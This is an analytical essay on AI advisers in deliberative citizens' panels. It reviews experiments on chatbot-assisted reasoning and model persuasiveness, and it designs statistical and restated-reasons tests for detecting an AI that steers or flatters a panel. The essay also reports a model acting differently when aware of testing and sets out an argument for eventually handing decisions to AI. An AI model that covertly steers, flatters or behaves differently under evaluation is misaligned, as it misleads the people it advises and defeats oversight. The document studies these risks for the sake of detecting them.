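The way people get information can still matter. In the weeks around California's November 2024 referendums, Ash, Galletta and Opocher (*BallotBot*) gave voters either an ordinary digital voter guide or a chatbot with access to the official guide. The chatbot users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. Organisers could likewise limit the AI to the panel's own library, to separate the benefit of help using the sources from the benefit of having more sources.

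Search-only assistance is getting harder to keep free of AI. Luettgau and colleagues point out that most search engines now show AI-generated summaries. The comparison would be cleaner if participants used a fixed library of documents, or a search engine with the summaries turned off.

### An AI that only asks questions

Li and colleagues found that a chatbot's questions can do more for the quality of group discussion than the same questions on a page. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), compares a question-only chatbot with one that gives answers. BIT, which applies research on behaviour to public policy, assigned people in the UK and US to four groups and analysed 3,793 of them. The first group had no AI, the second could open a chatbot if they wished, and the third had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering. The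 fourth had to do the same, but BIT had told their chatbot to ask questions instead of giving answers. All the chatbots ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Each scenario came in two versions. In one scenario, people had booked a hotel room for a club meeting when a library offered a better room for free. Half had already paid the hotel $300 and half had paid $30. Neither payment was refundable, but without AI, those who had paid $300 were 29 percentage points more likely to stay with the hotel. The first four rows of the table show the gap between the two versions of each scenario, in percentage points.

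| | No AI | Optional chatbot | Compulsory chatbot | Question-only chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting room: large or small payment already made | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Taxi route: bad or good luck last time | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Magazine: pointless extra option or none | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |
| Trolley problem: pull a lever or push a man | 71 | 66 | 67 | 56 |
| Median time (minutes) | 6.0 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
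| Finished the survey | 94% | 83% | 70% | 65% |

In the first two scenarios, a smaller gap means better reasoning, and the compulsory chatbot that gave answers helped most. The question-only chatbot had no significant effect in either. But answers can also do harm. In the magazine scenario, the chatbot could identify that the extra option was there to make the expensive subscription look good and still recommend that subscription.

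Only the chatbot that just asked questions made a significant difference on the moral question. This was the trolley problem, which asks whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five, either by pulling a lever or by pushing a man off a bridge. BIT's figures imply that about 14 percent of people without AI approved of the push, compared with about 27 percent of those who used this chatbot. BIT suggests that the chatbot's questions made people notice how similar the two cases are. But a follower of Kant sees a real moral difference between them, so treating them more alike isn't necessarily an improvement. Organisers therefore can't assume that an AI is neutral just because it never states an opinion.

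The high dropout rate makes these results less certain. More than a third of participants with the question-only chatbot dropped out, compared with 6 percent of those without AI. BIT calculated that, under worst-case assumptions about who dropped out, several effects could shrink a lot or even reverse, including the one on the trolley problem. The chatbots also took up to ten seconds to reply, so the trial doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of spending more time.

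A chatbot doesn't always do better than a written exercise. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 527 Americans either wrote an essay on a political issue or argued about it with a chatbot. Among people who defended their own view, those who used the chatbot moved 0.43 standard deviations further towards the other side than those who wrote essays. When people argued against their own view, the chatbot changed opinions no more than the essay did, and it left them less able to see the other side's perspective at that moment. Only 58 people wrote essays, so these comparisons are rough.

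### What a stronger model adds

The best evidence on the highest level of assistance comes from work tasks. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either no AI or one of 13 models. Experts graded their work on a seven-point scale. On analytical tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52 and people with any of the models averaged 4.34.

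Merali also had experts grade what the models produced alone. The grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training, and the best models scored above 6. But people who worked with a model averaged about 4.35 whether it was strong or weak, because they improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' drafts worse. Better models did save people time, about 8 percent for each year of model progress.

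If the older-model and frontier groups reached the same conclusion, the frontier model might still have had more to offer. Its users may have ignored its best points or failed to see why they were good. Organisers should also record what each model concludes on its own. Whether users benefit from a stronger model may depend on the task, though. In an earlier paper also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) ran an experiment with 300 translators and found that their grades rose when they had stronger models.

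### Does a weaker model steer less?

Organisers have little reason to treat an older model as a mild form of assistance that members could use with little risk of steering. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, post-training affected persuasion more than scale did, and a version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5, a model thought to be considerably larger.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found something similar with newer models. In two experiments with 19,145 people, they had seven models argue about immigration or the minimum wage. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive overall and xAI's Grok 4 was the least, though Grok 4 had scored about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge. A model can evidently do well on exams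 without being especially persuasive.

Instructions mattered as much as the choice of model. Telling GPT-5 to rely on information cut its effect from about 20 percentage points to 11, while the same instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from about 17 to 20. These models were used to persuade, so the ranking might be different for models that people ask for advice.

A weaker model may also mislead people by making more mistakes. Merali's grades suggest that weaker models do worse work on their own, and panel members won't always notice the mistakes. An older model that confidently gives the wrong cost for a policy could shift a panel's views more than a frontier model that gets it right.

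Comparing an older model with a frontier model can also hide a political leaning that both share. *PoliticsBench* (2026) placed seven of eight models left of centre by similar amounts, with Grok the exception. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites evidence that a model's size does not predict its political position. If the older model and the frontier model both raise support for a proposal by 6 points because they lean the same way, the difference between them will be zero. The effect of the leaning will appear instead in the difference between the question-only AI and the older model, where organisers could easily mistake it for the effect of better information.

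Adding frontier models helps only if they make different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula for correlated errors in a crowd, averaging the three is equivalent to using only about 1.2 independent models (1 / (0.77 + 0.23/3)).

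*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap most among accurate models and among models from the same developer. An older model from a different developer is therefore more likely to expose the frontier model's mistakes. But an older model from the same developer differs in fewer other ways, which makes it better for measuring the effect of capability, so one arm can't serve both purposes well.

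Some questions need an answer from a model built in another country. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues. China's DeepSeek consistently supported the Chinese government's positions, while most of the others opposed them. Changing the language of the prompt shifted models' positions more than any other method in the study, so asking the same model in two languages is an easy extra check.

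It may be better to keep one model and change a single property. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and message length in 2026, its effect fell by 4.2 points, or about 30 percent, although it was just as capable. Organisers could also compare versions of one model that differ only in post-training. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) includes such versions of a small Llama model in a study of medical exam questions. Participants answer a question, read a model's analysis, and can then change their answer and highlight the passages that influenced them. Such highlights would help show why a panel changed its mind.

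### Letting AI suggest but not justify

Organisers could also limit what an AI does while leaving it as capable as possible. Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, proposes that AI may help people discover options in ethical deliberation but must play no part in justifying the choice between them. The distinction comes from the philosophy of science, which separates how someone comes up with a hypothesis from what makes it credible.

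In Rivelli's procedure, a small group of experts first uses software to map what people have written about a problem. The experts then choose a guiding moral principle and have an AI turn it into several competing proposals, each written as explicit, step-by-step rules. A different group debates the proposals without AI. It can amend them or reject them all, and it must record its own argument for whatever it adopts. Afterwards, people monitor the results and revise the rules if they work badly. Rivelli suggests that a citizens' panel could take part in the stage without AI.

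Rivelli argues for the limit because, in Rivelli's view, only people can take responsibility for a moral claim. An AI can display an argument, but only a person can assert it. Someone might object that an argument is just as sound when a machine produces it. That seems right if the panel's purpose is to find the correct answer, but Rivelli's rule makes more sense if the panel's purpose is to give consent on behalf of other people.

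Rivelli thinks the most serious practical objection is that the second group will approve whatever the AI suggested. He replies that competing proposals make people compare, that explicit rules are easier to criticise than a fluent essay, and that people who must write their own reasons have to think. These replies are plausible, but they don't address omissions. Even if the second group is free to reject every proposal it sees, it may never think of one the AI left out. Organisers could have another group draft proposals without AI and mix them, unlabelled, with the AI's.

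Researchers could also test whether writing reasons helps. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), 65 students had to justify accepting or rejecting each of an AI's eight writing suggestions, while another 65 only had to accept or reject them. The same design could work for a panel judging an AI's arguments.

Rivelli's limit would fall between the question-only AI and the older model. Under it, an AI would list considerations on every side before the discussion and then take no further part. Comparing a group given this help with the question-only group would show the effect of the extra considerations. Comparing it with a group that has full use of the same model would show the effect of the AI's recommendations and its help with weighing the arguments.

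### Redefining the rungs as models improve

Any scale of assistance levels that names particular models will soon be out of date. Chen and colleagues began their first experiment in August 2025 with the most advanced models they could get. By early November they were running a second experiment because most of the developers had released better models.

The highest level of assistance should use whatever leading model the public is using when the panel meets. Organisers could define the older model by its age, for example as the best model from two years earlier, and give both models the same test to measure the gap between them. They should also check the question-only level, because a more capable model may ask more leading questions even under the same instructions.

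If every level of assistance changes over time, results from different years won't be comparable. Organisers could solve this by including one unchanged model in every round, preferably one they can run on their own computers so that no company can update or withdraw it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this model was the best available in 2026 and moved people by 8 points. In 2029 it moves them by 5, while the newest model moves them by 9. People now respond less to the old model, perhaps because they have already heard its arguments, and the newest model moves them almost twice as far. Comparing only the best model from each year would suggest that little had changed.

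## What a disagreement between assisted and unassisted panels shows

A disagreement between an assisted and an unassisted panel isn't enough to identify its cause. The AI may have steered or flattered the assisted panel, or it may have improved the panel's information or reasoning. Causes unrelated to the AI, such as differences in membership or chance, could also explain the disagreement.

| Cause | What happened | What else organisers would probably find |
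|---|---|---|
| Better information | The AI supplied relevant facts that the briefing lacked | Assisted members know more, including facts that count against their conclusion |
| Better reasoning | The AI exposed a mistake or an overlooked consequence | Unassisted members accept the point once somebody explains it |
| Steering | The AI moved people through slanted selection, false claims or apparent authority | The panel's stated reasons don't persuade people who never used the AI, or stop persuading them once they hear what was left out |
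| Flattery of existing views | The AI agreed with whatever each member already thought | Members on both sides move away from the middle |
| Different membership | The panels contained different kinds of people | The gap is there in the first survey, or opens as people drop out |
| Chance | One panel had a brilliant speaker or a domineering chair | A new pair of panels shows no gap |

Assisted and unassisted panels can disagree for several reasons at once. An AI might correct a false belief about costs and also leave out the best argument for the other side.

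Flattery is a kind of steering, since agreeing with someone gives them no reason for their view. It needs a separate row because it can move a panel's average without favouring either side. Suppose 70 percent of members start at 70 out of 100 on some proposal and the rest start at 30, for an average of 58. Discussion without AI draws the two camps to 60 and 40, and the average falls to 54. A flattering AI pushes them to 75 and 25, and the average rises to 60. The panels' averages end 6 points apart because the AI reinforced an existing majority. DeliberationBench gives some reason to take this seriously, since opinions converged in the deliberative polls but not after conversations with AI.

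### How far apart identical panels would land

Whole panels vary, as individual members do. Everyone on a panel has the same chair and hears the same speakers, so two panels with identical instructions and no AI would still finish some distance apart. Let σ be the standard deviation of individual answers, *n* the number of members in each panel and *k* the number of panels on each side. Let τ be the standard deviation between panels that remains however many members each one has. Chance alone will then keep the gap within this margin about 95 percent of the time:

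margin = 1.96 × √[2(τ² + σ²/*n*)/*k*]

With an individual spread of 25 points, a between-panel spread of 4 and panels of 100 people, the margin for one panel on each side is 1.96 × √[2(16 + 6.25)], or about 13 points. Organisers should treat any smaller gap as noise. With five panels on each side, the margin falls to about 6 points, or nearer 7 in practice because the organisers would have to estimate the spread from those same ten panels.

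Adding panels narrows the margin much more than enlarging them does. A single pair of 500-member panels has a margin of 11.5 points, almost twice that of five pairs of 100-member panels, although both designs need 1,000 people. Even with unlimited members, a single pair's margin can't fall below 11 points.

The between-panel spread of 4 points is an assumption. There is little evidence on the true figure because organisers rarely hold the same mini-public more than once. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021) describe the most detailed case in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*. In 2013 and 2014 they held three two-day citizens' juries in Scotland on the principles for deciding about windfarms. The juries had the same facilitators and format, but two of the five witnesses were different for the Coldstream jury. This table shows average support for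 wind power, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Jury | Windfarms nearby | Members | Start | After the witnesses | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream | None | 15 | 61.4 | 53.3 | 53.6 |
| Helensburgh | One proposed | 14 | 51.8 | 22.6 | 15.8 |
| Aberfeldy | A large one | 18 | 67.8 | 63.4 | 59.5 |

None of the juries had an AI adviser. Coldstream and Aberfeldy finished 6 points apart, easily within the range of chance for such small groups, and each had fallen by about 8 points. Helensburgh fell by 36. If Helensburgh had been the only jury with an AI adviser, the 38-point gap between it and Coldstream would have looked like overwhelming evidence that the adviser had steered the jury.

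Helensburgh differed from the other two towns in several ways. The recruitment company found that the people who did not turn up there were mostly moderate supporters of wind energy, and the one member who favoured windfarms felt like "the only one" throughout. A developer was proposing a windfarm in the area, and a nearby nuclear submarine base employed many local people, which may have made nuclear power more attractive to the jury. Thompson and colleagues chose the three towns because their circumstances differed, so their results overstate how much panels drawn from a single national pool would differ. But a few absences can distort any small panel, including one drawn nationally.

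Other juries have agreed more closely. In NIHR ARC Greater Manchester's *Citizens’ Juries on Health Data Sharing in a Pandemic*, three juries of 18 people from across England considered the same three uses of patient data, with the same facilitators and witnesses. According to the University of Manchester's *More transparency key to public support for health data sharing*, between 87 and 100 percent of jurors at least broadly supported each use. Even if all the dissenters had sat on one jury, most of its members would still have been in favour. This agreement is reassuring, but juries have little room to differ on questions where almost everyone agrees, and organisers are more likely to want a baseline for contested questions.

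Small differences in membership may grow during discussion. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, reconvened the same online juries on similar cases, changing everyone's pseudonym so that members didn't realise they had met before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion strengthened whatever majority existed at the start. This effect helps make results repeatable when the members stay the same. But if two panels have different members and start with narrow majorities on opposite sides, discussion could turn that small difference into a wide gap.

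Votes can exaggerate disagreement between panels. In *3D-printed models in the courtroom*, four small mock juries all reached unanimous verdicts, two of guilty and two of not guilty. Yet all but three of the jurors said they personally thought the defendant was guilty. Some juries acquitted because they considered the evidence too weak to convict. An organiser who compared only the verdicts would report total disagreement and miss how many jurors shared the same belief.

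The best way to learn how much panels vary on a particular question is to hold at least two unassisted panels on it. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* used a similar design in 2019, running an identical five-day process in Manchester and Coventry so that the results could be compared. If two unassisted panels finish 10 points apart, a 12-point gap between either of them and the assisted panel is little evidence that the assistance made a difference.

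### How much a gap should change the odds

Even if the gap between assisted and unassisted panels is too large to be due to chance, it could have several explanations. How much more we should suspect that the AI steered its panel depends on how likely steering was beforehand and how often panels would diverge without it.

Suppose the organisers think there is a 10 percent chance that the AI adviser steers people towards one side of the question. They expect the panels to diverge 60 percent of the time if it does and 30 percent of the time if it doesn't. In 1,000 comparisons like this one, they would expect the panels to diverge 330 times, 60 of them with an adviser that steers people and 270 with one that doesn't.

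| | Panels diverge | Panels agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser steers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Adviser doesn't steer | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

Steering is involved in 60 of the 330 comparisons that diverge, so a divergence raises the probability of steering from 10 percent to 18 percent. It is involved in 40 of the 670 that agree, so agreement lowers the probability to 6 percent. Even after a divergence, steering is much less likely than the innocent explanations combined.

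These inputs are assumptions, but not arbitrary. A comparison with five panels on each side would detect a true shift of 6 to 7 points about 60 percent of the time. The 30 percent includes about 5 percent for gaps due to chance, and the rest is for gaps due to better information, better reasoning and the other causes.

The strength of a divergence as evidence of steering depends only on the ratio between how often panels diverge with steering and how often they diverge without it. Here the ratio is 60 to 30, so a divergence doubles the odds of steering. Organisers could raise the ratio by removing other causes of divergence in advance, for example by giving both panels an excellent briefing and replacing absent members with similar people. If panels without steering diverged only 10 percent of the time, a divergence would raise the probability of steering from 10 percent to 40 percent.

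A larger gap between the panels isn't always stronger evidence that the AI steered people. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems told to change people's minds moved them by about 13 points. An AI adviser without that instruction probably wouldn't produce a gap of 38 points within a few weekends, so organisers who found one should first check whether the panels' members differed from the start.

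### Why agreement is weak comfort

Agreement between two panels is only weak evidence that the AI is safe. In the example above, agreement cut the probability of steering by less than half, even with five panels on each side. A single pair would reveal the same shift only about 17 percent of the time. If other causes made a single pair diverge 10 percent of the time, agreement would lower the probability of steering only from 10 percent to 9.

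Agreement between the panels can also hide AI influence. Secret AI use by unassisted members narrows the gap between the panels, and AI influence from before they met shifts both in the same direction. Two effects within the assisted panel can also cancel out. Suppose the AI corrects an inflated estimate of a policy's cost, which raises support by 7 points, but plays down the policy's benefits, which lowers support by 7. Average support then matches the unassisted panel's, even though the AI has misled members about the benefits.

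Agreement on one question is also weak evidence that an adviser is fair on another, since it might be fair about assisted dying and slanted about the regulation of AI companies. Even a long run of agreement doesn't rule out steering. If panels agreed on 50 questions and there was still a 6 percent probability of steering on each, organisers should expect steering on about three of them.

An AI adviser may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made in 43 percent of transcripts.

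### Giving the reasons to the other panel

The most direct test for steering is to take the assisted panel's reasons, remove the AI, and see whether they persuade anyone else.

After both panels vote, organisers would list every reason the assisted panel gave for its conclusion. Experts from different sides would remove false claims. People would then restate the remaining reasons in plain language, without mentioning the AI or the panel's conclusion. Half the unassisted panel's tables, chosen at random, would discuss these reasons. To control for the extra discussion, the other half would spend the same time reviewing their own reasons.

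Suppose the assisted panel finished at 62 and the unassisted panel at 50. The tables that discuss the restated reasons then rise to 58, and the others rise to 51. The reasons account for 7 of the 12 points between the panels. The remaining 5 points might come from the AI's fluency or authority, from something the restatement left out, or from chance. With 50 people in each half, chance could produce a difference of about 6 points, even after adjusting for first answers, so organisers would want to repeat this test across several panels.

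If the assisted panel's reasons fail to persuade the unassisted panel, that doesn't prove the AI steered the assisted panel. Members who have already voted may be reluctant to change their minds, and a dull summary can make a good argument less persuasive. A useful check is to also give the unassisted panel's reasons to the assisted panel. If each panel moves towards the other, both probably had reasons worth hearing. If neither moves, stubbornness becomes a more plausible explanation.

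Even if the AI's reasons persuade the second panel, they may still be misleading, because a selection of true but one-sided reasons could mislead the second panel as easily as the first. Organisers should therefore add a second stage in which both panels hear the strongest objections that the AI left out. If support drops in both, much of it depended on the AI's selection of reasons.

### When reasons make no difference

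The restated-reasons test assumes that reasons are what move people. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, give some grounds for doubting this. They studied everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 or sell it online for $300.

In their third experiment, 663 people in the UK answered a dilemma on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one. They then used a chatbot called AdviceAI, which gave them sensible advice about other problems. Finally, they saw its advice on the original dilemma and answered again. The advice always recommended the selfish option, but it came in three versions. The first gave good reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. The second gave no reasons and restated the dilemma to fill the space. The third gave absurd reasons, including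 a prediction by fortune-telling squirrels.

Advice with no reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. The reported averages imply that advice with good reasons moved them about 10 points, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Advice with absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the AI's recommendation unless something in the advice looks obviously wrong. They also cite an experiment by Krügel and colleagues, in which adding a short justification to ChatGPT's advice on a life-and-death dilemma made it no more persuasive.

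Deference can be reasonable if it depends on the adviser's record, as when a patient follows a good doctor's advice without understanding the biochemistry. In the second experiment by Landes and colleagues, participants' deference did not depend on the adviser's record. Some of the 490 participants first got ridiculous answers from AdviceAI, such as a suggestion to deal with lazy teammates through daily interpretive dance. These participants rated it far less trustworthy than those who had got useful answers did. When both groups then saw the same advice on a dilemma, there was no detectable difference in how much it influenced them.

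In the first experiment, 189 people read identical advice labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a PhD. They considered the philosopher more reliable, but the advice was equally persuasive under either label. An unassisted panel may therefore defer to its expert witnesses just as an assisted panel defers to its AI, and a difference between the panels' conclusions could simply mean that the two authorities recommended different things.

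These results suggest that the restated-reasons test should also include some tables that hear only what the assisted panel concluded, without its reasons. If those tables moved as far as the tables that got the reasons, the reasons probably didn't cause the shift. Organisers couldn't find this out by asking participants. In the third experiment, people who saw good reasons were more likely to report that the reasons had made them rethink, even though they had not moved significantly further than people who saw none.

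The experiments have limits as evidence about panels. The good reasons for selling the laptop online contained little that participants couldn't have worked out for themselves, but a briefing on pensions or nuclear waste might contain a lot. The third experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from good reasons, and it had no group that answered twice without advice. Participants read four sentences alone about a low-stakes problem, while panel members have hours to talk and must defend their views to people who disagree. In the longer political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, persuasion rose with the number of factual claims, so the content of the advice may matter more there. Deference might be strongest when a question is unfamiliar and members are tired, but nobody seems to have tested this on a panel.

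### What members know, who moved and when

A test of factual knowledge can help distinguish better information from a slanted selection of facts. Before the panels meet, experts on both sides would agree on, say, ten facts that favour the proposal and ten that count against it. Suppose unassisted members finish knowing four of each. If assisted members know eight of each, the AI has informed them well. If they know nine of the favourable facts and four of the unfavourable ones, they know more in total, but their knowledge is lopsided, which a single score out of 20 would not show.

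This matters because facts are persuasive. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* describes a pessimistic scenario in which rival camps recruit different facts to support their side, and invent them when they run out. An AI could steer a panel using only true statements, by choosing which ones to present.

Organisers should also check whether the members who learned most changed their opinions most. A clear link would support the information explanation, but the lack of one would not refute it, since Thompson and colleagues cite research on deliberative polls that found that knowledge gains had no effect on opinion change. People may also learn facts that push their opinions in opposite directions, or forget a fact after it has changed their mind.

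Organisers should plot each member's change against their starting answer, because flattery by the AI should make supporters more supportive and opponents more opposed. If most of the movement came from people who had used the AI heavily, that would be stronger evidence of its influence than an equal shift across the whole panel. But members chose how much to use the AI, and the heavy users may have been the ones who were most open to changing their minds anyway.

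Repeated surveys can also help show what caused a disagreement. The Scottish juries answered the same questions at the start, after the witnesses, after a break of two or three weeks, and after their final discussions. About four fifths of Helensburgh's fall came on the first day, while the witnesses were giving evidence. If the answers of two panels surveyed this way had diverged before the assisted panel first used its AI, organisers could rule out the AI as the cause of that part of the gap.

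If assisted and unassisted panels start to differ after the AI is introduced, the discussion that followed might still have caused the difference. Organisers should therefore also survey members after they use the AI and before they talk to one another, as Li and colleagues did.

### Repeating the comparison after a break

Organisers can repeat the comparison with new members to test whether the gap arose by chance, or bring the original members back after a month without AI to test whether it lasts. In the second test, the unassisted panel can serve as a control for ordinary forgetting. Suppose its members moved 10 points during their discussions and kept 8 of them a month later. If assisted members kept only 3 of the 12 points that the AI had added, ordinary forgetting probably does not fully explain the loss.

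The later meeting is also a good time to give the unassisted panel the restated reasons, because its members will feel less attached to their first vote by then. The assisted members could meanwhile try to explain their conclusion to a stranger without notes. People who can give their reasons and answer an obvious objection have probably made the view their own, whatever first led them to it.

### Combining the results

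A follow-up test changes the probability of steering in the same way as the original gap between the panels. Suppose the restated reasons fail to persuade the unassisted panel in 70 percent of cases where the AI steered people and in 20 percent of cases where it did not. A failure is then 3.5 times as likely if the AI steered people. After the panels diverged, the odds of steering were 2 to 9, a probability of 18 percent. A failure raises the odds to 7 to 9, a probability of 44 percent. If the reasons do persuade the unassisted panel, the probability falls to about 8 percent.

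The starting probability still has a large effect on the answer.

| Probability of steering at the start | After agreement | After a divergence | After a divergence and a failed restated-reasons test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 4% | 13% |
| 10% | 6% | 18% | 44% |
| 30% | 20% | 46% | 75% |
| 50% | 36% | 67% | 88% |

Two people could accept every result and still disagree about whether steering was likely, because one put the chance at 2 percent beforehand and the other at 30. A higher initial estimate makes sense if the developer stands to gain from one answer, or if advisers from other companies lead people to a different answer.

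Organisers can multiply the results of several tests only if the tests are independent. A second result of 3.5 to 1 would raise the probability from 44 to 73 percent, but only if it could have come out differently for reasons unrelated to the first result. If the unassisted members are just stubborn, they will reject the restated reasons in June and again in July, and the second refusal adds almost no evidence. Combining a knowledge test with a restated-reasons test is more informative than repeating either one, because the two are likely to go wrong for different reasons.

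Researchers could replace these guesses with measurements by running a series of small panels and instructing some of the AI advisers to covertly favour one side. The analysts would not know which advisers were slanted, and everyone would be told the truth afterwards. The researchers would then count how often the panels diverged and how often each follow-up test detected the slant, and use those rates in place of 60, 30, 70 and 20 percent. Until somebody does this, organisers should publish their estimates before the panels meet, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the result.

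## Whether unaided judgment can check a far more capable adviser

Giving the assisted panel's reasons to the unassisted panel is a useful test for steering by the AI only if people can recognise a good reason when they hear one. That assumption seems fair while AI advisers reason about ethics roughly as well as the people they advise. If advisers became far better, the unassisted panel might reject a correct conclusion because its members couldn't follow the argument. How much this matters depends on whether the panel's job is to set a standard of correctness, warn of drift or give consent.

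### Why a better adviser should disagree with people

A gap in ability does most damage to the panel as a standard of correctness. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right. An adviser gets such questions right with probability *a* and an unassisted panel with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the panel is

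*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *p*)]

The table shows what happens as the adviser improves while the panel stays at 60 percent.

| Adviser's accuracy | How often they disagree | Chance that the panel is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 50% |
| 80% | 44% | 27% |
| 95% | 41% | 7% |
| 99% | 40% | 1.5% |

The panel and the adviser disagree almost as often at the bottom of the table as at the top, but at the bottom the panel is hardly ever right when they disagree. Anyone who used this panel as the standard would mark a nearly perfect adviser wrong on two questions in five. Bentham's Bulldog makes the same point about chess, arguing that a beginner with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's moves would only make Carlsen play worse.

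History gives the argument some support. Unassisted panels in many past societies would probably have approved of slavery or judicial torture, and an adviser that objected would have been right to disagree with them.

But the formula takes *a* as known, and nobody knows how accurate any adviser is about ethics. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an adviser is right only half the time on moral questions, and a 90 percent chance that it is right 99 percent of the time. If it disagrees with a panel that is right 60 percent of the time, the probability that it is the less accurate kind rises only from 10 to 12 percent. If the panel is right 98 percent of the time, that probability rises to 65 percent.

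Human judgment is therefore a good check on questions where people are already very reliable, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun. A wrong answer to one of these would be a strong reason to distrust an adviser. But an adviser could answer all of them correctly and still be badly wrong about the questions a long reflection is meant to answer, such as how many people should exist in a thousand years.

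### How mathematicians check an AI's proof

In some subjects, people can check a reasoner that outperforms them. In 2026 AI systems proved many mathematical results that people had failed to prove. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson lists several in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, including one on the "parallel repetition" of quantum games. In such a game, two players who share entangled particles but can't communicate answer a referee's questions. The problem is how fast their chance of winning every round shrinks when they play many rounds at once.

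Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that the chance shrinks polynomially, and had always meant to prove that it shrinks exponentially. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he recalls giving the problem to GPT-5.5 about a month before OpenAI's proof appeared, without much progress. When the proof arrived, he presumed it was correct before studying it, and mentioned that there was supposedly a Lean version.

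Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a proof's eloquence doesn't affect whether it passes. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem they care about, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

Mathematicians may be able to follow and assess an argument that they couldn't find themselves.

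### What could play that part in ethics

Formal proof can settle a small part of ethics. It can show that several attractive principles contradict one another, but not which of them to give up. For example, totalism ranks populations by adding up everyone's welfare, while a critical-level theory counts an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some threshold, say 10. Totalism ranks a billion people with a welfare of 5 each above ten million people with a welfare of 100 each, and the critical-level theory ranks them the other way round.

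| Theory | A billion people at 5 | Ten million people at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 5 billion | 1 billion |
| Critical level of 10 | −5 billion | 0.9 billion |

Totalism favours the larger population, while the critical-level theory treats it as worse than having nobody. The proof assistant Lean could confirm all the arithmetic, but both theories are consistent, and the dispute is over which premise to accept. A panel can assess a premise only by hearing what follows from it, considering objections and asking whether it still seems right.

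That kind of assessment may be much harder than following a proof. Wei Dai has drawn an analogy with the polynomial hierarchy, which computer scientists use to classify problems. Anyone can quickly check a completed sudoku, but to confirm that a chess move forces checkmate two moves later, a player has to consider every reply and find a winning answer to each. Problems with more rounds of move and reply are higher in the hierarchy. Dai worries that several approaches to aligning AI would mostly speed up work on problems low in the hierarchy, while philosophy may belong high up or outside it.

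Moral arguments look more like the chess problem than the sudoku. An argument succeeds if it survives every objection, and an objection succeeds only if no reply defeats it. A panel that thinks of five objections has explored a tiny part of the tree of objections and replies. The card puzzles that groups solve so well are easy to check, because one member can explain the right answer in a minute and nobody has a good objection.

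Training could make the problem worse, because philosophers who score an AI's arguments will sometimes reward bad ones whose flaws they miss. After this training, an AI could be fully aligned, in the sense that it sincerely tries to help, and still hold a persuasive but mistaken ethical theory. It would then convince people of the theory in good faith, and they would have no straightforward way to find the error.

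One proposed remedy is to penalise an AI whenever it convinces people of something provably false. This might make it bad at persuading people of false conclusions in general, including in ethics. The person who proposed this doubts that it would work. It also depends on errors in ethics resembling errors that people can prove are wrong.

AI could also be far better at science than at philosophy without anyone noticing. Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares this possibility to early image generators, which made impressive pictures of people with six fingers. Image generators have since improved, partly because anyone can count fingers, but a theory of population ethics has no feature that is so easy to check.

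### The case for handing decisions over

Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, still thinks AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He expects them to be wiser and faster than people, and thinks they could also be more virtuous, because developers can aim directly for honesty and compassion, whereas evolution selected people for leaving descendants.

Bentham's Bulldog rejects the compromise in which people consult AI but keep the final say, because he expects them to ignore moral advice they dislike. Many people conclude that eating meat is wrong but keep eating it. People make the moral changes they mind least, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones they are most reluctant to correct. He suspects that neglect of wild animals is one of these errors, and that neglect of conscious digital minds may become another.

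He sets demanding conditions for a handoff. People should have strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, and the AIs should have stable values that change only for good reasons. The AIs should also have done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then shared high-stakes decisions with people for a time. If the handoff comes early, he would like a legal process that lets people take back control.

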